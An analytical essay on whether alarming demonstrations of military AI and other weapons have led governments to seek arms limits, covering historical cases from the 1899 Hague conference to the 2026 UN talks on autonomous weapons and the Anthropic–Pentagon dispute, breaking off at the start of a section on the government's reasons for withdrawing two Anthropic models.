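Even a government that is alarmed and willing to pay may not get useful weapons in time. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, identified eight kinds of obstacle in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace:

1. Technical problems: the best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions.
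2. Cultural inertia: officers often try to fit new systems into old ways of fighting.
3. Bureaucratic processes: two separate offices managed Replicator's Switchblades, one for the aircraft and one for the munition.
4. Political obstacles: Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its older Global Hawk drones to pay for something better.
5. Industrial challenges: one manufacturer said that drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States, where military drones cannot use Chinese parts.
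6. Testing and evaluation: the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but did not enter operations until 2019.
7. Integration: in 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.
8. Oversight: pilots waited about five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

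More money can pay for research and factories, but it does much less to change how officers think. The US Army had this problem with drones it already owned. In Iraq in 2006, it paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and a commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. One pilot thought the pairing was the future of warfare. But when the army began experimenting with Apaches and drones under one command in 2014, it saw this only as a stopgap while it retired its scout helicopters. It chose the ageing Shadow drone, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

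This successful demonstration in combat, by the army's own troops, still produced no useful change. Steckler blames a culture that rewarded officers for persisting and gave junior commanders few ways to report that something wasn't working. His squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

Some obstacles are justified. Steckler thinks the Pentagon should keep its testing and oversight but modernise them, because soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust and commanders must remain responsible for the use of force. The US Army, for example, rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, where it often jammed in battle.

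Simple systems can get past many of the obstacles. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using it in combat within a year. But Iran had already shown that the design worked, and LUCAS did not require the army or navy to reorganise around it. Large numbers of autonomous drones would need new training, new supply chains and a way to avoid collisions with friendly aircraft.

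Steckler expects a major war to remove many of the obstacles, as the war in Ukraine did there. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. But even in a war, it would take time to build factories and replace the Chinese parts on which many drones depend. Even proven weapons take time to have an effect. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, which had been in service since the 1970s. The first ones arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

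## Do states that are behind react differently from states that are ahead?

A government with the best military AI may see a striking demonstration as proof that its investment is paying off, while one that has fallen behind may see a threat. The writers who proposed the eight criteria for a warning shot therefore suspect that backlash, if it happens at all, may be confined to governments that lag in AI and have good enough intelligence to know it. Their hypothesis combines three claims:

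- Governments that are behind find out that they are.
- They feel threatened by the gap.
- They try to limit the technology instead of catching up.

In the best-documented cases, governments that were behind worried about the gap but seldom chose limits over catching up. Even those that asked for limits did not necessarily oppose the technology, because a government may want its rival to stop building a weapon while continuing to develop its own.

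States don't always notice that they are behind. The Soviet Union learned how easily the US Navy could track its submarines only because a spy ring told it. Well-documented cases also overrepresent states that noticed, because historians have no reaction to study when a government never notices a gap.

### Russia and the Hague conference of 1899

In the 1890s, armies began to replace their old field guns, which jolted backwards with every shot, so crews had to aim them again. France's 75-millimetre gun, which entered service in 1897, absorbed the recoil and so could fire about 15 rounds a minute. Stevenson argues in *Field Artillery Revolution* that France's lead in artillery helped to deter a German attack in 1905.

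In early 1898, Austria-Hungary was starting to introduce quick-firing guns. Russia had no comparable gun, and its war ministry faced a bill of about 120 million roubles to match them. The war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested a deal in which neither country would buy them, according to *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Age. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, favored a broader, international moratorium. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he reasoned that ten years of it could bring the leading military powers down to Russia's level.

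Tsar Nicholas II called for a conference in August 1898. He may have been more idealistic than his ministers, but Russia wanted to keep armaments at their current level and did not ask anyone to disarm (Hawkins, 1986, *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*). In a circular the following January, Russia suggested banning new types of firearm and more powerful explosives (Econlib, *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament*).

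The other powers refused. A German delegate told the conference that his country was not collapsing under the cost of its army. History Today's *Hague Rules OK* recounts that the delegates instead agreed on rules for conducting war. Russia adopted its own quick-firing gun in 1900.

Germany was also behind, since it had just bought a field gun without the French recoil system, although French secrecy may have kept it from knowing how far behind it was. But Germany could afford to catch up, and it opposed a freeze and rebuilt its guns over the following decade. Russia therefore probably asked for limits as much because it lacked money as because its artillery was inferior.

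### The Soviet response to "Star Wars"

The Soviet Union tried almost every kind of response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructed the Soviet decisions from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry.

The Soviet Union responded first with diplomacy, proposing a treaty in August 1983 to ban weapons in space and halting tests of its anti-satellite weapons. Podvig found that both steps continued earlier Soviet efforts, so they may not show that falling behind led the Soviet Union to seek limits. Soviet negotiators later insisted that the two countries could not cut their nuclear missiles without limits on missile defence.

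Soviet industry wanted to build systems like those of the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In July 1985, the government approved two huge research programmes, one for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and the defence industry used SDI to win more support for them. The space programme included the Mir space station.

The Soviet government did not advertise the programmes approved in July 1985. That December, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet Union was "not getting involved in any adventures" like Star Wars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. He and other officials talked instead about countermeasures, such as coating missiles to deflect lasers. Their public statements were therefore an incomplete guide to the Soviet reaction.

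Countermeasures did eventually become the main response. In 1987, the government approved plans to defeat SDI mostly with technology that Soviet industry already had:

- Faster-burning engines would give American weapons less time to hit a missile during launch.
- Rotating the missile would stop a laser from heating one spot.
- Decoys would make it harder to find the real warheads.
- Ground-launched interceptors would attack American satellites.

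Soviet engineers also studied fitting a large missile with eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. The Soviet Union never deployed most of these measures, because they were contingency plans. But in 1987 Soviet leaders effectively dropped their demand that SDI be limited before they would negotiate arms reductions, and Podvig argues that having these plans gave them the confidence to do so.

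By then, the negotiations were restraining Soviet weapons as well. Before launching a prototype laser spacecraft in May 1987, Soviet officials cancelled its weapons experiments, apparently because they might affect the talks. A software error then kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

The Soviet case supports the hypothesis only in part. Soviet leaders wanted limits, but partly because they struggled to resist their own defence industry's demands for a programme to match SDI. They also had a good basis for judging how far behind they were, because the Soviet Union had spent much of the 1970s trying to build lasers for missile defence and had given up on one major project in 1978. Its experts could therefore tell that SDI would be difficult, and a commission chaired by Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000. A government without that experience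 might have been more frightened.

### China after the Gulf War

In early 1991, a US-led coalition used precision weapons and stealth aircraft to defeat Iraq's large army in six weeks. Within days of the ceasefire, China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, ordered an army-wide study of the war. In June, Communist Party leader Jiang Zemin said, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment."

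*Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel, 2018) reports that in January 1993 China adopted a strategy of preparing to win local wars fought with high technology. Its generals wanted "fists" (mobile naval, air and missile forces that could reach a crisis quickly) and "assassin's maces" (advanced weapons for subduing an enemy). The armed forces rewrote their doctrine and cut 700,000 troops in two rounds that began in 1997 and 2003. Fravel mentions no attempt to negotiate limits on precision weapons.

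Fravel finds the change puzzling because Chinese leaders considered their region safer than at any time since 1949. They were worried about what would happen in a future war, perhaps over Taiwan, but did not expect an attack soon. A lagging government can therefore respond to a gap without feeling any immediate threat.

The Gulf War may not have been the only cause. Lai (2016), in *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*, notes that the January 1993 meeting came 13 months after the Soviet Union broke up. The breakup left the United States without an equal rival and gave Chinese officers another reason to study American methods. But they had begun their study nine months before the breakup, and the new strategy's emphasis on technology closely matched their conclusions about the Gulf War.

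China took almost two years to adopt a new strategy after the initial alarm. Fravel attributes the delay to divisions in the Communist Party after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Party divisions had also delayed China's response to the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which led the US Army to rewrite its main manual. The Chinese general Su Yu warned in 1975 that Soviet armour would be too strong for the Chinese army's traditional methods, such as throwing grenades through a tank's sight openings. But the party was deeply divided in the last years of Mao Zedong's rule and for some time after his death in 1976, and China changed its strategy only in 1980, four years after the US Army published its new manual. Domestic politics seems to explain this difference in speed better than the two armies' relative strength does.

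### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

The AI demonstration that most impressed Chinese officers may have been a program playing the board game Go. AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, calls the match against Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment" and credits it with setting off a government rush into AI.

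In April 2016, a leading Chinese military journal published a summary of a workshop on what AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol meant for command decisions. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, found that China's armed forces had held several high-level seminars on the match. She wrote that they were learning from a game, when they had usually learned from other countries' wars. Many Chinese military strategists saw AlphaGo as evidence that AI could analyse a complex situation and plan at least as well as a human commander.

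Some of these writers predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for people to follow. Keeping a human in control of every decision could then be a disadvantage. The prospect alarmed them, but they treated it as a reason to give AI a larger role in command rather than to use it with restraint.

Go is also a poor model of war. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise millions of games. A commander, by contrast, has incomplete information and an enemy who tries to deceive them. AlphaGo's victories were good evidence that AI was improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could run a battle.

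In July 2017, less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan as a high-level design for bringing AI into society, the economy and national security. The plan also called for using AI in command decisions, war simulations and defence equipment.

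China almost certainly began work on a plan of this size before the Ke Jie match. Kania reported in early June that China had already issued several national science plans involving AI, set up a national deep learning laboratory under the technology company Baidu, and begun a major research project called "AI 2.0". A government plan for the internet economy had also made AI one of its 11 priorities in July 2015, before either match.

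The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has published another explanation for the military's interest, which is that Chinese strategists were reacting to the Third Offset Strategy. The United States launched this effort in 2014 to preserve its military lead with new technology, including AI and autonomous systems, and Chinese strategists had followed it closely from the start.

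The explanations are compatible. American plans could have persuaded Chinese officers that military AI mattered, and AlphaGo could then have made the idea vivid to leaders who did not read defence papers. The match against Lee Sedol took place 16 months before the national plan, so it had more time to influence the plan than the later match against Ke Jie. Government drafts from before and after March 2016 would show how much changed, but nobody has published them. Kai-Fu Lee's account is the most dramatic, but he invests in Chinese AI and so has some reason to prefer a story about a national awakening.

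### What China is buying and what it proposes

The New York Times' description of China "mirroring" American systems comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 requests for bids that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. The study found much that resembled American work, including software to combine data from many sensors and help commanders choose targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

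But the study also found many requests meant to counter American strengths. The armed forces wanted AI to recognise submarines from underwater sound, map ocean noise and temperature, and track satellites. American submarines are generally quieter than Chinese ones and could be decisive in a war over Taiwan, so China has good reason to spend money finding them. Other projects had no close American equivalent. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* highlights systems to predict social unrest and manipulate what an adversary believes.

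These requests show what China wants, but not what it has. Many were for small experiments with deadlines of three to six months, and the study could not establish which ones produced anything useful. Secret projects were outside its scope. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the Chinese armed forces have adopted AI.

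China has also called for rules. In a position paper for the United Nations, it urged countries to keep military AI safe and under human control and to avoid seeking "absolute military advantage". In 2026, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington told The New York Times that China had proposed international frameworks and favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude".

China's purchases are consistent with two explanations. It may be trying to slow its rival while it catches up, or it may want rules but be unwilling to disarm before everyone accepts them. China's support for general principles can't show which is right, because those principles require little of it. An offer to let foreign inspectors check its own systems would be much stronger evidence that it wants limits.

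According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, many Chinese defence scholars worry that their armed forces trail the United States in developing and fielding AI, but they also see AI as a unique opportunity to catch up or move ahead.

After the Beijing parade, Pentagon officials believed the United States was behind in uncrewed combat aircraft. A country can lead in one technology and trail in another, so it makes little sense to sort governments permanently into leaders and laggards.

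### Europe's joint defence against drones

In February 2026, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Poland announced that they would develop a joint air defence system against drones. European governments had seen in Ukraine how much damage cheap drones could do, and they doubted that the United States would protect them. A more direct warning came in September 2025, when around 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. NATO sent fighter jets to shoot some of them down, though the jets and their missiles cost far more than the drones.

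The five countries chose to counter the threat and share the cost with allies. Their plan doesn't require Russia's consent, and a defence against drones is useful whether or not AI controls them. The plan is therefore good evidence that the countries are alarmed about drones, but weak evidence that they are alarmed about AI.

### Why a lagging state may not want a freeze

A government's attitude to limits depends on where it expects to be in a few years as well as where it is now. Suppose that a leader has 500 autonomous aircraft and builds 100 a year, while its rival has 300. The table shows the position after five years if the rival builds slowly or quickly:

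| | Today | Rival builds 60 a year | Rival builds 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rival | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Leader's advantage | 200 | 400 | −50 |

A freeze would keep the leader's advantage at 200. The slow builder should welcome a freeze because the gap would otherwise double, but the fast builder should refuse one because it expects to overtake the leader. Russia in 1898 resembled the slow builder, while Chinese scholars who see AI as a chance to move ahead are thinking like the fast builder.

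The leader, by contrast, gains from a freeze only if its rival is catching up. So if both sides agree on the forecast and care only about relative numbers, they will never both want a freeze. An agreement becomes possible if their forecasts differ, if both want to save money, or if both fear an accident that would hurt them equally.

This helps explain why a leader sometimes proposes limits and a laggard rejects them. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. It continued its own programme and tested a bomb in 1949.

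### How cost and organisation decide the response

A state that is behind can copy the technology, counter it, find allies or seek limits on it. It often does several of these at once, as the Soviet Union did, but its money and organisation limit how well each can work.

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that even rich states can struggle to copy innovations that require a large reorganisation. After the Gulf War, China had to buy new missiles and also get its army, navy and air force to fight together. It was still reorganising them for this in 2015.

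Countering is usually the best choice if the new weapon has a weakness that is cheap to exploit. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, accepted in 1985 that a missile defence would make sense only if adding to it cost less than the extra Soviet missiles needed to overcome it. If each extra decoy costs $1 million and countering it costs the defender $5 million, the country that is behind in technology can win the financial contest. Fravel notes that the 1999 war over Kosovo showed that precision weapons were powerful, but that an army could blunt them by camouflaging its tanks. Camouflage requires little money and almost no reorganisation.

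Few small states can afford the experts, data and computers needed to train an advanced AI model, so they often depend on partners. Mishra and colleagues point out that these states can now license a model, because leading companies have dropped their bans on military use. Licensing closes part of the gap quickly, but it leaves the buyer dependent on a foreign company that could change its terms or withdraw the model during a crisis.

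Limits are easy to propose, but seeking them is the only one of the four responses that cannot work without the rival's agreement. A state has the strongest reason to seek limits when it cannot afford to copy a weapon, has found no cheap way to counter it and has no ally to help. Such a state also has little to offer in return. Russia was in roughly this position in 1899, and Germany had no need to accept its proposal.

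## When has a demonstration led to restraint?

Governments have sometimes agreed to limits after an alarming display of a weapon, but the limits seldom stopped anyone from developing it. Restraint takes three forms:

- **Limits on use** are rules about what armed forces may do with a weapon.
- **Limits on access** restrict who can have the technology, through secrecy, export licences or a company's refusal to sell.
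- **Limits on development** stop or slow work on the technology itself.

Only limits on development count as backlash in the strict sense. A government can accept the other two kinds of limit and keep building better weapons. Poison gas killed or injured more than a million people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed a protocol against using it in war. The protocol allowed them to keep making gas, and several countries had large stocks during the Second World War.

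### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The most ambitious attempt to limit weapons development followed the bombing of Hiroshima, probably the most convincing weapons demonstration in history. In March 1946, a US government committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be an obvious violation.

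The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

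The American and Soviet governments both understood what the bomb could do, so a more striking demonstration would not have helped. They disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some.

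In August 1946, the United States did adopt a limit on access, a law that prevented officials from sharing nuclear weapon secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The law needed no other country's agreement, but Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

### From Castle Bravo to the 1963 test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about six million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, on American weather staff and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died in September.

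People in Japan stopped buying tuna, and more than 30 million of them signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Only a month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, made a simple proposal to halt testing.

A treaty still took more than nine years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The hardest problem was how to check for underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

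It is hard to say how much Castle Bravo contributed to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The test explains why people worried about fallout better than it explains the treaty's timing, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments less than a year before they signed.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. President Kennedy promised his military chiefs an extensive programme of underground tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests in all, most of them after the treaty. China did not sign the treaty and tested its first bomb 14 months later.

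The 1963 nuclear test ban formally limited development, because testing is part of development, but it left underground testing as a good substitute for the tests it prohibited. In Tan's model of a race to build general AI, a disaster that both sides share gives neither a reason to slow down. In 1963, the two sides removed most of the shared harm from testing and continued the race.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

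Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then spent several years gathering evidence from doctors, lawyers and laser specialists.

In 1995, a Chinese state company exhibited the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, at arms fairs and advertised that it could injure people's eyes two or three kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disrupt optical sights but could also have blinded people. That autumn, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind and cancelled the rifle project. In October, governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot spare civilians.

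The protocol forbids governments to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows them to develop and make these weapons. It also permits lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if they occasionally blind someone, so armies kept nearly everything they wanted from lasers.

The Chinese exhibition may have encouraged restraint by reminding American officials that a cheap laser could blind their own soldiers. But the ICRC's campaign was already years old, so the exhibition was at most one of several causes.

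### Conditions that helped

Four conditions seem relevant to whether alarm led to an agreement:

| | Baruch Plan | Test ban | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Development and access | The most polluting tests | Use and access |
| Harm to a country's own people | Only in a future war | Fallout in peacetime | Only in a future war |
| Military value given up | Very high | Low, since underground tests could continue | Low |
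| Ready proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main rivals willing to sign | No | Yes | Yes |

All three cases had a ready proposal, so having one was not enough to produce restraint. Saying that rivals were willing to agree explains little, because it almost restates the result. Their willingness itself needs explaining, and the two successful agreements required them to give up much less than Baruch's plan would have.

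Low military value may also make checking compliance less important. The laser protocol has no inspection system, but an army gains little by cheating if it hardly wants the weapon. But three cases cannot establish a rule, and historians are more likely to study treaties that governments signed than proposals that nobody took up.

Military demand for autonomous weapons looks more like demand for the atomic bomb than for blinding lasers. The Ukrainian and Russian armed forces increasingly want drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, and the Pentagon is creating a command for autonomous warfare.

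### A fictional demonstration

Campaigners against autonomous weapons tried to create an alarming demonstration themselves. In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes, and showed it to diplomats at the UN in Geneva. It begins with a company executive demonstrating a palm-sized drone on stage. The drone recognises a face, flies at a dummy's head and fires a small explosive. Fictional news reports then describe swarms of these drones killing US senators and university students.

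The film is visceral and leaves no doubt that AI is responsible. But special effects could produce the same film whether or not the technology exists, so, in terms of the earlier Bayesian example, it should not change a viewer's estimate of whether anyone can build the weapon. It could still give viewers a new idea, such as using cheap drones to assassinate thousands of people.

In a published reply, Paul Scharre argued that governments had little reason to mass-produce such drones for attacks on civilians and that defences would improve. Russell and several colleagues answered that most of the components already existed and that protecting whole populations would be very difficult.

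The film reached millions of people, but its effect on governments is unclear. Campaigners counted 22 governments in favour of a ban in November 2017 and 30 in 2020, and many of the new ones might have joined anyway.

By 2026, the Future of Life Institute was using the film's title for real weapons. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". The claim has some basis, since an experimental Russian drone with AI killed three people in Zaporizhzhia that July. But that was a single attack drone, and officials who remember the film may imagine swarms that hunt people by their faces.

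### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty by 2026. That autumn, 164 states supported a UN resolution on these weapons, according to the ICRC. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that in August 2026, with no treaty in sight, the UN and the ICRC warned that a race towards greater autonomy had already begun.

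The convention's 128 member countries held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

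The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

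Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how supporters of a treaty gave ground during the week:

1. They began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. That night, it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
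4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By 3:30, countries would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions allowing them to agree to any negotiations. Løvold favours a treaty, but the other reports agree on the result. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

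The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that countries had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Much of the legal argument was about whether the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons. Russia contended that these laws already cover such weapons, and the laws do require every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote them without automated targeting in mind. The two sides could agree that a careless attack is illegal and still disagree about whether a machine should ever be allowed to select a person as a target.

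The conference gives little support to the hypothesis that countries behind in AI will be the ones to seek limits. Russia trails the United States and China in advanced AI, but it did more than any other country to block negotiations. Many of the strongest supporters of a treaty have small armed forces and would give up little by signing one.

Tegmark and Løvold both want supporters to continue in another forum, where a few countries could not stop them. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way, outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers can restrain its members, but some may withdraw when they most want the weapon.

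Tegmark also argues that disarmament can succeed when countries are hostile to one another. The 1963 test ban supports this claim, although the negotiators succeeded partly by leaving out the tests that were hardest to check.

### What the United States and China said in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

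The scope of the promise is uncertain. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as covering major military strikes and notes that neither government had explained how it would work. A rule limited to major strikes might not apply to a single drone that chooses which truck to hit.

Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this general principle could apply equally to a chatbot. Xi had asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments did agree to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship,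 according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If they meant the promise seriously, they could define it in that plan.

The promise, as Bessent described it, would limit use, but perhaps not by much. The drone that chose its own target in Sweden in January 2026 might comply, because a person started the mission and a pilot stood by. A strike that an officer approves in Maven with a few clicks would certainly involve a person. A stricter rule would have to specify which decisions a person must make, what information they need and how much time they should have.

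In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower, more specific promise, that people would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Neither government has linked the 2024 or 2026 promise to a particular demonstration of military AI, so it is hard to count either as a response to a warning shot.

### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the best-known restraint in the United States has come from companies and their employees. In early 2018, Google staff learned that their company was working on Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract end in 2019 and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

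Google staff objected to Maven's purpose and to their own part in it. Its performance can't have been what alarmed them, because the early software was often wrong. Their protest limited the Pentagon's access to AI by removing one supplier, but Google continued to develop AI, and other companies took over the work on Maven.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and thought that a private company should not be able to overrule the armed forces. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without human involvement.

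On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to replace some of them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes this as retaliation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

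This was not backlash in the strict sense either, because Amodei thought autonomous weapons might eventually be important for defending democracies and offered to help make them more reliable. His objection was close to that of Jack Shanahan, who wanted more testing before armed forces relied on such models.

A supplier has little power to limit how its product is used if the customer can easily switch. Anthropic had some bargaining power because replacing a model can take time. US forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. But Anthropic could not stop the government from choosing a company with fewer conditions.

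### Reactions to the school strike in Iran

The missile strike on the school in Minab on February 28, 2026, came closer to a public warning about military AI than anything else in the war. Iranian officials said it had killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, more than 100 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had checked it.

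No public evidence establishes that AI caused the mistake. News reports in March said a preliminary military inquiry had pointed to out-of-date target data from when the building was part of a neighbouring naval base. That fits Shanahan's guess about an old database entry. AI might still have contributed if software passed on the entry without a warning, but it may have had no role if planners had approved the target long before the war.

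The strike could meet the attribution criterion for a warning shot even if people are wrong to blame AI. But a campaign for new rules would be fragile if it depended on a claim that an official inquiry might later disprove. The strike could also encourage investment in AI, since Shanahan thought a better system might have recognised the school.

Congress's response mostly concerned how AI is used. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to keep people responsible for lethal force and nuclear launches, and to restrict the use of AI for domestic surveillance. The bill closely matches the issues in the Anthropic dispute, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers were reacting to Minab.

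The available polls can't settle the question. Reuters/Ipsos found at the start of the war that only about one in four Americans approved of the attack on Iran, but most respondents would have known nothing yet about the school or Maven. Pollsters could have measured the effect on attitudes to AI by telling a random half of respondents that software might have helped choose the target, then asking everyone the same questions, but no such poll appears to be public.

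### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In cybersecurity, US officials imposed a limit within days. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Both were offline by the end of June 12.

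#### What the government ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers, which the letter had not required.

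The government then relaxed the controls in stages:

- On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).
- On June 30, it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On July 1, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

The controls lasted 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported.

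#### Why it acted

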